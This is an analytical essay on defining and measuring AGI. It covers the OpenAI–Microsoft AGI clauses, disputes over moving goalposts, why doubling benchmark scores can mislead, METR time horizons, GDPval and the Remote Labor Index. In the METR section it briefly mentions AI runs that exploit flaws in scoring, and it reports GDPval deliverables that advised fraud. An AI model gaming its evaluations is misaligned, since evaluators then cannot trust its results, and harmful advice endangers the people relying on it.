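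For several years OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025).

In December 2024, The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum to which its earliest investors were entitled. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the condition about outperforming people at work. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

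Profit is easier to measure than general ability, but it is a poor substitute for it. Marcus objects in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* that, by this definition, the iPhone would have achieved AGI long ago. The definition could also miss a system that matched people at everything, because such a system might earn little if competitors sold equally good ones cheaply. The figure would not have prevented every dispute either. The reported wording required the *ability* to generate the profits, so the companies could have argued over a forecast years before the money came in.

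In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure again. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim (OpenAI, 2025). Six months later, Microsoft published an amended agreement that replaced the main conditions with dates.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
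| Exclusive rights for Microsoft | Until AGI | None |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

Under the October terms, OpenAI would have paid Microsoft until a panel verified AGI, so OpenAI had a reason to want a low bar and Microsoft had a reason to want a high one. The panel kept either company from making the decision itself. But the announcement didn't name a test for the panel to use, and Scientific American asked how the panel was supposed to decide. One limit in the agreement was easier to measure. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, caps on computing would apply to the models.

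In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later, they agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the clause no longer has any effect. Neither company said that a dispute over AGI was the reason. In the announcement, they described the change as a way to simplify the partnership and make it more predictable. Fixed dates such as 2030 do both, because no expert panel has to decide whether they have been reached.

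The change also lowered the stakes of talking about AGI. According to Huxiu, Greg Brockman pointed out at the Astra briefing in September that the term was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft. Under the previous October's terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have sent the question to the panel, and Microsoft's exclusive rights and years of payments would have depended on the answer.

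### Moving the goalposts

Enthusiasts often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts whenever AI succeeds. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that each time a machine acquires an ability that once seemed uniquely human, people dismiss that ability as merely mechanical and redefine "real intelligence" to exclude it. Scientific American reports a thought experiment in which most people in 1995, shown today's AI, would call its intelligence humanlike or even superhuman.

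The AI safety researcher Abram Demski says that GPT-4, released in 2023, was human-level AGI by a definition he might have accepted in 2014, and that he would be moving the goalposts if he denied it. He argues that on most tasks a person can describe and complete entirely in text, GPT-4 did at least as well as a randomly chosen human. Critics pointed out that it couldn't write a coherent series of novels or complete a large engineering project, but most people can't do these things either.

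A reply to Demski accepts that this is a reasonable use of the words but calls it unhelpful. It argues that humans matter so much because they can keep making technological progress without limit, and that "AGI" should refer to that ability. Demski would rather call AI with that ability "transformative AI". Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 a score of 27%, but this doesn't refute Demski either, because their test covers much more than text and sets a higher standard than matching a random person.

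Sceptics reply that a machine can pass a test without having the ability the test was supposed to measure. In a 2023 post, Marcus quotes a review by Facebook researchers, which found growing evidence that leading models exploited accidental statistical patterns in test data instead of learning meaning as people do. On this view, it is reasonable to drop a test after a machine passes it, because the pass has revealed a flaw in it.

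The same post shows that each side can accuse the other of moving the bar. Shane Legg had defined AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks that people can typically do, and complained that some people now wanted a bar that most humans wouldn't pass. Marcus replied that Legg was lowering the bar. He argued that AGI should be reliable as well as better than typical, because nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person at arithmetic. They disagreed partly about what AI should be compared with, and a typical adult and a reliable machine are both coherent standards.

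People can also disagree in good faith about whether AGI has arrived. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares approaching AGI to driving towards a region whose edges blur as you get closer. From far away, everyone agrees on the direction and nobody needs to know exactly where the region begins. As they get closer, the travellers discover that they disagree, because they always had slightly different borders in mind. Huxiu argues that the continuing dispute is itself a sign that AGI hasn't arrived, because crossing the threshold would end the argument. If Irving's comparison is right, the argument could continue long after many people would say AGI had arrived.

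An objection to a system that has passed the bar is fair if the critic named the missing ability before the pass and the system still lacks it. If the system now has that ability, the critic should drop the objection, and replacing it with a new one would be moving the goalposts. An ability that nobody mentioned until after the pass might still reveal a real flaw in the test, but the critic should then state the new requirement clearly enough that a later system could meet it.

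The timing matters because every system fails at something. Suppose a system has 95 of 100 abilities. A critic who has seen the results can always find a missing ability, while one who names an ability at random beforehand has only a 5% chance of picking a missing one. If 50 critics each name one this way, though, the chance that at least one of them is right is about 92%. The missing ability should therefore have been named beforehand by the same person who makes the objection, or have been on a list that many people had accepted. The comparison group should also have the ability, which is Demski's point about the novels.

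The chess example supports the sceptics more than Hofstadter's argument suggests. According to Scientific American, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would be able to understand Shakespeare, service a car, joke, fight and handle office politics. Deep Blue could do none of these 27 years later. Sceptics who had wanted a machine with that range of abilities could fairly say that winning at chess wasn't enough, but those who had said that chess alone required general intelligence owed an explanation.

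In mathematics, the objection that AI can only look up existing solutions no longer holds. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems. The mathematician who maintained the list of problems pointed out that the model had only found solutions in existing papers, and OpenAI deleted the post. According to Huxiu, the company announced in August 2026 that an internal model had solved ten open problems, and it released 249 pages of manuscripts and proofs that a computer could check.

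ARC Prize had thought that AI might eventually solve unfamiliar puzzles but would need far more trial and error than people do. It had to give up that expectation when Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 proved it wrong.

Some objections to Astra are harder to judge. Independent researchers and benchmark designers say its record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation rather than general intelligence, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. If they are right, Astra should do much worse on new tests for which nobody has tuned the prompts. These critics could name such a test and a score in advance.

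The same questions apply to people who lower a bar. Marcus accuses OpenAI of replacing a definition based on flexibility with one based on economic value, and then with one based on profit. He accuses others of redefining AGI to fit whatever AI can already do. Forrester, by contrast, published its definition 13 months before announcing that Astra had met it, and didn't change the wording. That is a fair way to declare success, though the definition requires much less than most others.

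Marcus says his goalposts haven't moved, and his record mostly supports him. He still defines AGI as flexible, general intelligence that is at least as resourceful and reliable as a person's. He says Goertzel and Legg accepted this definition. His concrete tests go back at least to June 2022, when he and Wadhwa challenged Musk to a bet about AI in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022).

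The list of tasks did change. Marcus's earlier tests included working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. His bet with Brundage leaves that out because neither man wanted the result to depend on progress in robotics, and this made the bar easier to meet. But the bet also includes prize-winning books and discoveries that an ordinary adult could never produce, which made it much harder. Marcus published the new list before any system had met the old one, and he agreed it with an opponent, so he wasn't moving the goalposts to avoid conceding that a system had passed.

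Some of the weaknesses that Marcus named in 2023 have since shrunk. He wrote that language models couldn't stick to the explicit rules of a game, but Astra can now work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. He also said that models couldn't reliably write summaries without making things up. That objection still partly holds, since OpenAI's launch post reports a hallucination rate for Astra.

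Marcus's main doubt about Astra is whether its abilities are robust, and he suspects it will have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Reliability has been part of his definition from the start, so he is entitled to raise it. But the definition doesn't specify how reliable a system has to be, so only Marcus can say when one has met it. The bet with Brundage, by contrast, has a pass mark, a deadline at the end of 2027 and judges other than Marcus.

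## What does it mean to double a benchmark result?

The meaning of "doubling" a benchmark result depends on the scale that the testers use, and on one popular scale it has no meaning. Some people suppose that AI will be able to replace workers once it doubles today's best AI result. This rule sounds exact and avoids most of the choices that a bar requires, since it needs no human baseline and no argument about the threshold.

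### Doubling a percentage

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks a system gets right. The table shows the effect of doubling that percentage from different starting points. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 80% means odds of 4, or four successes for every failure.

| Score | Failures in 100 tasks | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 95 to 90 | multiplied by 2.1 |
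| 20% to 40% | 80 to 60 | multiplied by 2.7 |
| 40% to 80% | 60 to 20 | multiplied by 6 |
| 60% to 120% | impossible | impossible |

Suppose an office gives 100 tasks to an AI system and has an employee redo every task the system gets wrong. When the score rises from 5% to 10%, the employee's work falls from 95 tasks to 90, and the employee may not notice the difference. When the score rises from 40% to 80%, the work falls from 60 tasks to 20.

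The shortcut often gives no bar, because a score above 50% can't double. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra on five tests ranged from 41.4% to 97.6%, and only the lowest, for office automation, could double. Applying the shortcut would therefore mean ignoring the tests on which AI does best.

On many tests, a system that knows nothing can also score above zero. If each question has four options, it scores about 25% by guessing. If it later scores 50%, it probably knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest (1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/2). Its score has doubled, but its knowledge hasn't, because it started with none.

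One alternative is to halve the failures, which is possible from any score below 100%. A system that scores 60% would need 80%, and one that scores 90% would need 95%. This rule works better than doubling the score for an office that has to correct every mistake, but worse where failures do little harm, as in a search for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In that search, a system that succeeds 10% of the time finds twice as many proofs as one that succeeds 5% of the time.

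Statisticians usually compare gains at different levels using the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has 1.39 and 20% has −1.39. In many models of ability, a given improvement adds the same amount to the log-odds on every question. An improvement that multiplies the odds by six, for example, would raise a score of 40% to 80%, but 5% only to 24% and 80% only to 96%.

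The best results on FrontierMath Tier 4 show how much the choice between scores and odds matters. The record rose from 6.3% to 38% and then to 97.6%. The first rise multiplied the score by six and the second by only 2.6. But the first rise multiplied the odds by nine and the second by about 65. Neither comparison is exact, because Epoch AI revised the set of problems in between. The 65-fold increase also depends on Astra having failed only one problem, since a second failure would have cut its odds from 40 to 1 to about 20 to 1.

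### Doubling an index

A single benchmark can't track AI progress for long, because the weakest models score close to zero on hard tests, and easy tests soon saturate. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale for comparing models over time.

The index uses item-response theory, a set of statistical methods that examiners developed to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. In the simplest version,

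log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

Suppose Model A takes only an easy test and scores 50%. Model B takes the easy test and a hard one, and scores 88% and 50%. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 88%. A score of 88% corresponds to log-odds of about 2, so B's results make the hard test 2 units harder than the easy one. B is 2 units more able than A, and C is 2 units more able than B. A and C have never taken the same test, but the method puts C 4 units ahead of A and predicts that C would score about 98% on the easy test.

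With many models and benchmarks, no set of abilities and difficulties fits every result exactly, so a computer searches for the set that fits best overall.

These results determine only the gaps between models. If we give the easy test a difficulty of 0, the three abilities are 0, 2 and 4, and C seems to be twice as able as B. If we give the easy test a difficulty of 100, the abilities are 100, 102 and 104, and C seems to be only 2% ahead. Both sets of numbers predict the same test scores, because the formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty. Someone has to anchor the scale by deciding where zero goes and how large a unit is.

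Likewise, a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C, because the Celsius scale puts zero at the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, which is not a doubling. On an interval scale like this, only differences have meaning. Weight is on a ratio scale, where zero means none, so "twice as much" is true in both pounds and kilograms.

The ECI has no natural zero. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the index does not tie ability to any outside quantity that people can interpret. Without that tie, Epoch can combine many benchmarks, but the resulting number is harder to understand.

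Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an ECI of 166 for Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Doubling Astra's score gives 332. But Epoch could subtract 100 from every score and fit the benchmark results equally well. Astra would then have 66, and doubling that gives 132, which corresponds to 232 on the present scale. A bar set at twice Astra's score would therefore be 100 points lower on the same evidence. If Epoch instead subtracted 160, the three models would have 6, 4 and 2, and Astra would seem three times as capable as Sol. Either subtraction would leave the two-point gaps between the models unchanged.

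In *General capability*, a post about measuring AI progress, Lewis (2026) argues that nobody has a true interval scale for AI capability, on which one more unit always represents the same amount of improvement. Every available measure tracks something related to capability but not identical to it, so a measured gap can be larger or smaller than the real one. On this view, a two-point lead is good evidence that Astra is better than Fable 5.1 on the benchmarks in the index, but it doesn't establish how much better.

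The lead also depends on which benchmarks go into the calculation. Lee gives Astra a record 170 on a version of the index for mathematics. On the version for software engineering it has 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167. (Newer models have since overtaken both. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names those two as the leaders on the ECI.)

An interval scale does allow one kind of doubling, a doubling of speed. If an index rises by 10 points in one year and 20 in the next, it rose twice as fast in the second year, and adding 100 to every score would not change that. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, contains a threshold of this type. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold when capabilities progress at twice the fastest rate the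 company sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution plausibly explains the increase.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) If Lewis is right about the gaps, this ratio is less reliable than it looks, because a point gained in 2026 may represent more or less progress than a point gained in 2024. In any case, a threshold for speed warns about the pace of research but doesn't specify a level of ability at which AI could do anyone's job.

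### Doubling a task length

METR's time horizon measures ability in human working time, which is on a ratio scale, so a four-hour task is twice as long as a two-hour task whether we count in hours or minutes. The method relies on METR's finding in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the time a human expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether an AI system succeeds at it. METR suggests that AI agents often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

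METR first collects tasks that a program can mark as solved or unsolved. Most are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and its January 2026 suite has 228 tasks. METR then hires professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, and times them on the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI.

METR calculates the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4). One slow worker raises this less than they would raise an ordinary average. Nguyen and Fithian report that a typical task has about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get a valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

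Next, the AI system attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for runs in which it exploited a flaw in the scoring. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(t)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and a depends on how able the system is. Each doubling of t raises log₂(t) by 1, so it lowers the system's log-odds of success by b. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

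A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the AI works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. The two hours are the time a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer, would need, which is longer than a colleague already familiar with the project would take.

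### What one doubling buys

METR's first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, in August 2025, was a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts that links to METR's report. These two figures are enough to work out the slope of the curve. The longer one is 137 minutes, and

log₂(137 / 25) ≈ 2.45

so it is about two and a half doublings longer than the other. Between them, the log-odds fall from 1.39 (for 80%) to 0 (for 50%). The slope is therefore

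b ≈ 1.39 / 2.45 ≈ 0.57

If a later system has the same slope as GPT-5 and twice its horizon, its log-odds of success on any given task are 0.57 higher. The next table applies this to a task that takes a person 2 hours 17 minutes.

| Doublings after GPT-5 | 50% time horizon | Chance of success on the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 h 17 min | 50% |
| 1 | 4 h 34 min | 64% |
| 2 | about 9 hours | 76% |
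| 3 | about 18 hours | 84% |
| 4 | about 37 hours | 91% |
| 6 | about 146 hours | 97% |
| 8 | about 585 hours | 99% |

One doubling raises the success rate on a task that takes a person just over two hours from 50% to about 64%, so the system still fails more than a third of the time. Requiring 99% before trusting the system with that task is a very demanding standard, because reaching it takes about eight doublings. By then the system would have an even chance of completing a task that takes a person more than three months of full-time work.

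We can use the same slope to compare the percentage doublings in the first table. On a set of equally difficult tasks, going from 5% to 10% would correspond to about 1.3 doublings of the time horizon, and going from 40% to 80% would correspond to about 3.2.

These calculations assume that different systems have the same slope, which has some support. Nguyen and Fithian compared a shared slope with METR's original method, which gives each system its own. The shared slope predicted results on unseen tasks better on 11 of 12 measures. But the last rows of the table go far beyond the longest task METR had when it tested GPT-5, and nobody knows whether the curve keeps its shape there.

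If we run the calculation in the other direction, GPT-5 would succeed 99% of the time on tasks about half a minute long. This figure is only an illustration, and METR does not publish 99% horizons, because an accurate estimate would need many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and hard to time people on reliably. The estimate would also be very sensitive to faulty tasks, since even a perfect system would have no 99% horizon if 2% of the answer keys were wrong.

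METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends. If the slope is constant, the 99% horizon must do so too, since it is then a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and the two double together. The 99% horizon would still be hundreds of times shorter.

A 50% success rate can be an average over tasks that a system always completes, tasks it always fails, and tasks with mixed results. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the systems that Nguyen and Fithian studied, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task had the same outcome every time. If each attempt were independent, we would expect about 60% based on the fitted curve. A user who could tell in advance which tasks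 a system always completes would do much better than 50%, without any doubling.

### How reliable are the horizons?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line that this assumption implies with a flexible curve, fitted the curve to some families of tasks and used it to predict the results on the others. The curve did better than the straight line on all 12 measures, although for most individual systems the improvement was too small to be certain.

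The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes a couple of minutes, so a small improvement in ability can extend a system's horizon across most of that range. According to Nguyen and Fithian, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A doubling is still well defined in minutes, but one doubling can represent much more progress than another.

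This makes the half-minute figure for GPT-5 even more doubtful, because the calculation passes through the flat part of the curve. It has less effect on estimates for the strongest systems, whose 50% horizons are well above 30 minutes, because the straight line and the flexible curve nearly coincide there. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth in the horizons, but they see no reason why the straight line should continue for much longer tasks. The curve could flatten again or become steeper.

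Their method also estimates each system's ability directly, on a scale with no natural zero, like the ECI. Surprisingly, when they stretched and shifted those estimates to fit METR's chart, the two matched almost perfectly, and more closely than their own improved time horizons did. METR's numbers may therefore measure ability well but give the wrong task lengths in places. If so, the steps on METR's chart are informative, but the claim that a system can handle tasks exactly twice as long is less certain.

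The human times are another source of error. METR's analysis treats each one as exact, even when it comes from a few people or from an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in November, allowed for this uncertainty. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. An error in the same direction on every task, as large as the typical difference between two people, would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

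That factor describes a hypothetical error, but it shows why the trend is more reliable than the individual figures. If every human time is too short by a factor of 2.3, every horizon is too short by the same factor, and the ratio between any two horizons is unaffected. A measured horizon of 10 hours would then really be 23 hours, or about 4 if the error went the other way. ErnestScribbler mentions one bias that could alter the trend and that the public data can't rule out. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, whose fast times would make long tasks look shorter than they are.

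This robustness is the best argument for setting a bar at a multiple of today's result. Two testers who disagree about how fast professionals work could still agree that the horizon has doubled, but only if they used the same tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how the group revised its task set, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53, and then re-estimated the horizons of some older models.

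| 50% time horizon | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Ratio | 2.1 | 1.5 |

If the bar had been twice GPT-5's horizon, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 would have passed on the original tasks and failed on the revised ones. Neither estimate was precise enough to show whether it had cleared the bar. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 on the revised tasks ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so its horizon could have been anywhere from below GPT-5's central estimate to more than three times that estimate.

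### From five hours to a working week

The measured horizons soon grew too long for the tasks used to measure them. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The longest at the time was about five hours, for Opus 4.5. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts, less than two months old, already felt much too conservative.

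The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. To locate the 50% point, a tester needs some tasks that the system usually completes and some that it usually doesn't. The revised suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Once a system could do most of them, few failures were left to show where its limit was. A couple of lucky or unlucky runs could then move the estimate by many hours.

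In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The chart therefore could not reliably show whether a model had met a bar of, say, 24 hours, however capable the model was.

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the exponential trend continues for some abilities, though models did worse on tasks that need judgement.

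According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that cites The Information, recent models such as Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours. If this is a 50% horizon, like METR's usual headline figures, it is at the upper end of Cotra's January forecast, which gave a one-in-five chance of a horizon longer than about 40 hours.

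The doubling time depends on the period that the tester chooses. METR's estimates in January were 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The latest figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days. It is therefore much faster than the long-run trend, but it doesn't show a further acceleration compared with METR's estimate for the most recent models in January. (The tasks have changed since then, so small differences between the figures may not mean much.)

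### A bar at twice today's result

Suppose an employer announced on 20 November 2026 that AI would be ready to replace its staff once the best time horizon doubled from about 40 hours to 80. If the recent trend continues, AI will meet that condition in early March 2027, so the announcement is little more than a prediction that the trend will last another 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year.

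The shortcut also has a poor record. The horizon doubled about every seven months between early 2019 and early 2025. Someone who applied the rule after each doubling would have announced about ten times that AI could replace workers, starting with systems that could barely write a coherent page. None of those doublings was special, and the rule gives no reason to think the next one is different, so its answer depends on when someone applies it.

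For some work, today's systems might be close enough to what an employer needs that one more doubling would be enough. But this defense of the rule depends on a particular level of ability, and it would be clearer to name that level. The employer would have to specify how long the tasks are and how often the system must succeed.

GPT-5's slope gives a rough idea of how much depends on the second of these. At that slope, a system with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 7 hours and a 99% horizon of 8 or 9 minutes. Without another doubling, it would almost meet the needs of an employer who wants day-long tasks done and can tolerate one failure in five. If the employer could tolerate only one failure in a hundred, the 50% horizon would have to be about 2,250 hours, which is more than a year of full-time human work. Reaching that from 40 hours would take nearly six doublings.

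Six doublings would take just under two years at 3.6 months each, or about three and a half years at the older pace of seven months. Both estimates assume that the doubling time stays constant for tasks far longer than anyone has tested. They also apply only to self-contained tasks that a computer can score, which METR considers much "cleaner" than most paid work.

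## What do tests built from paid work show?

Some tests come closer to paid work than METR's tasks do, because their designers used real paid jobs or modelled the tasks closely on them. The results vary widely. In two of these tests, both described in papers from October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons with experienced professionals in one and completed 1.7% of the projects in the other.

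### One deliverable against another

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's attempt to measure economically valuable work. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, these are the occupations with the highest total pay among those that consist mostly of digital tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a finished deliverable such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet.

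To grade an AI system, another professional from the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables, including the human expert's. Each comparison takes over an hour, so OpenAI did this for only 220 of the tasks. The AI wins if the grader prefers its deliverable to the expert's, and ties if the grader thinks the two are equally good. The best system in the paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time.

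When a score counts both wins and ties, a system needs more than 50% to match the expert. If two equally good professionals compete and graders call 20% of the comparisons ties, each wins 40% and scores 60%. A system that scored 50% at that tie rate would be slightly worse than its human opponent.

Equal results would also show only that the AI produces the deliverable as well as a person does. The request tells the AI what to produce and supplies the information it needs, whereas an employee often has to find these things out. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on communication with other people, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. In their tests, GPT-5 did worse on shortened requests that no longer explained where to find the data or how to approach the problem.

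Somebody has to check the AI's work too. The paper estimates how long a task takes if an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the whole task when the result isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's time, R is the review time, H is the time the expert would need alone, and w is the model's win rate. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109 minutes. For GPT-5, M was about four and a half minutes and w was 39%, so the expected time is 360 minutes, which saves the expert 44 minutes compared with working alone.

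If GPT-5's win rate doubled to 78%, the expected time would fall to 202 minutes and the saving would more than quadruple, also to 202 minutes. But even if the model won every time, the expert would still spend almost two hours checking each deliverable. The formula also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes. Graders called about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

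The 47.6% figure is too old to describe the best AI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* pointed out that OpenAI did not publish a newer one when it released GPT-6 Astra. The omission was odd because GDPval matches the company's definition of AGI more closely than any test in the launch post.

### Complete freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built from finished jobs instead of commissioned questions. They paid 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork for samples of past work. After filtering these and adding some projects from elsewhere, they had 240 projects, in fields including architecture, product design, animation, games and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the input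 files and the work the professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

Three human evaluators compare the AI's version of each project with the professional's. The AI succeeds if a majority decide that its version satisfies the brief at least as well and that "a reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI succeeds.

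The evaluators agreed with each other 94% of the time, but high agreement is to be expected when almost every deliverable fails. Two evaluators who each rejected 97% of deliverables at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, completed six projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. Evaluators judged 46% of the AI deliverables they analysed to be poor quality and 36% to be incomplete. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The six completed projects were also cheaper than average, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

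The record has risen quickly since then. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave these results:

| System | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (previous record) | 4.2% |

Early reports, including Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026), put the top score at 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls had interrupted the evaluation of Fable 5 after 218 of the 240 projects. The partial and full scores imply that Fable 5 completed 35 of those 218 projects and three of the remaining 22, or 15.8% overall. All these results predate Astra and Fable 5.2.

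Better models explain only part of the increase. The new tests gave each system up to 24 hours per project, access to more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 costs more to run, so its budget was $150 per project, compared with $50 for each of the other two.

Doubling the best score from October 2025 would not have shown that AI could replace freelancers. That score was about 2.5%, and at 5% clients would still have rejected 19 out of 20 deliverables. By the following July the best score had reached about 16%, and clients would still have rejected about five out of six. Another doubling would bring it to about 32%, and a client with 100 such projects would then need a professional for 68 of them instead of 84.

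### Thousands of ratings by workers

METR's steep curve implies that AI can quickly go from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) call this pattern a crashing wave. The alternative is a rising tide, in which AI improves gradually on short and long tasks alike, giving workers more warning.

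The researchers, at MIT's FutureTech group, started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the worker's time, then wrote two concrete examples of each task. The study included more than 40 models, and five of them attempted each example. People with experience of the job then rated the answers from 1 to 9. A 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits as minimally sufficient, an 8 means average quality, and a 9 means superior quality.

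The first version of the paper, in April 2026, used more than 17,000 ratings on over 3,000 tasks. It found that making a task ten times longer lowered the chance of success at the minimally sufficient level only from 60% to about 52%. When Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's data, the slope of success against task length was about three and a half times as steep.

A revised version in July had more than 60,000 ratings on over 6,000 tasks and reached the same conclusion. Mertens and colleagues report that, on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% for models from the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% for those from the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, where success again means minimally sufficient work.

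In the April paper, the length of task that the best models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 3.8 months. This is close to the recent pace of METR's time horizon, but success rates in the April paper fall much more slowly as tasks get longer. A doubling therefore raises the success rate on any particular task by only two or three percentage points, compared with 14 points for GPT-5 on METR's curve.

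Mertens and colleagues warn that a slight rise in a nearly flat line would produce an extremely short doubling time with almost no additional automation, so they prefer to report the change in success rates. They also calculate that the failure rate halves every 2.4 to 3.2 years. Someone could therefore report the same results as AI's abilities doubling every four months or as its failures halving about every three years.

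The Remote Labor Index gives some support to the idea of a rising tide, in which AI improves on short and long tasks together. The newest systems' success rates did not fall on projects that had taken professionals longer. The time a project takes people is evidently a poor guide to its difficulty for AI when the work includes tasks such as transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled person but still hard for AI.

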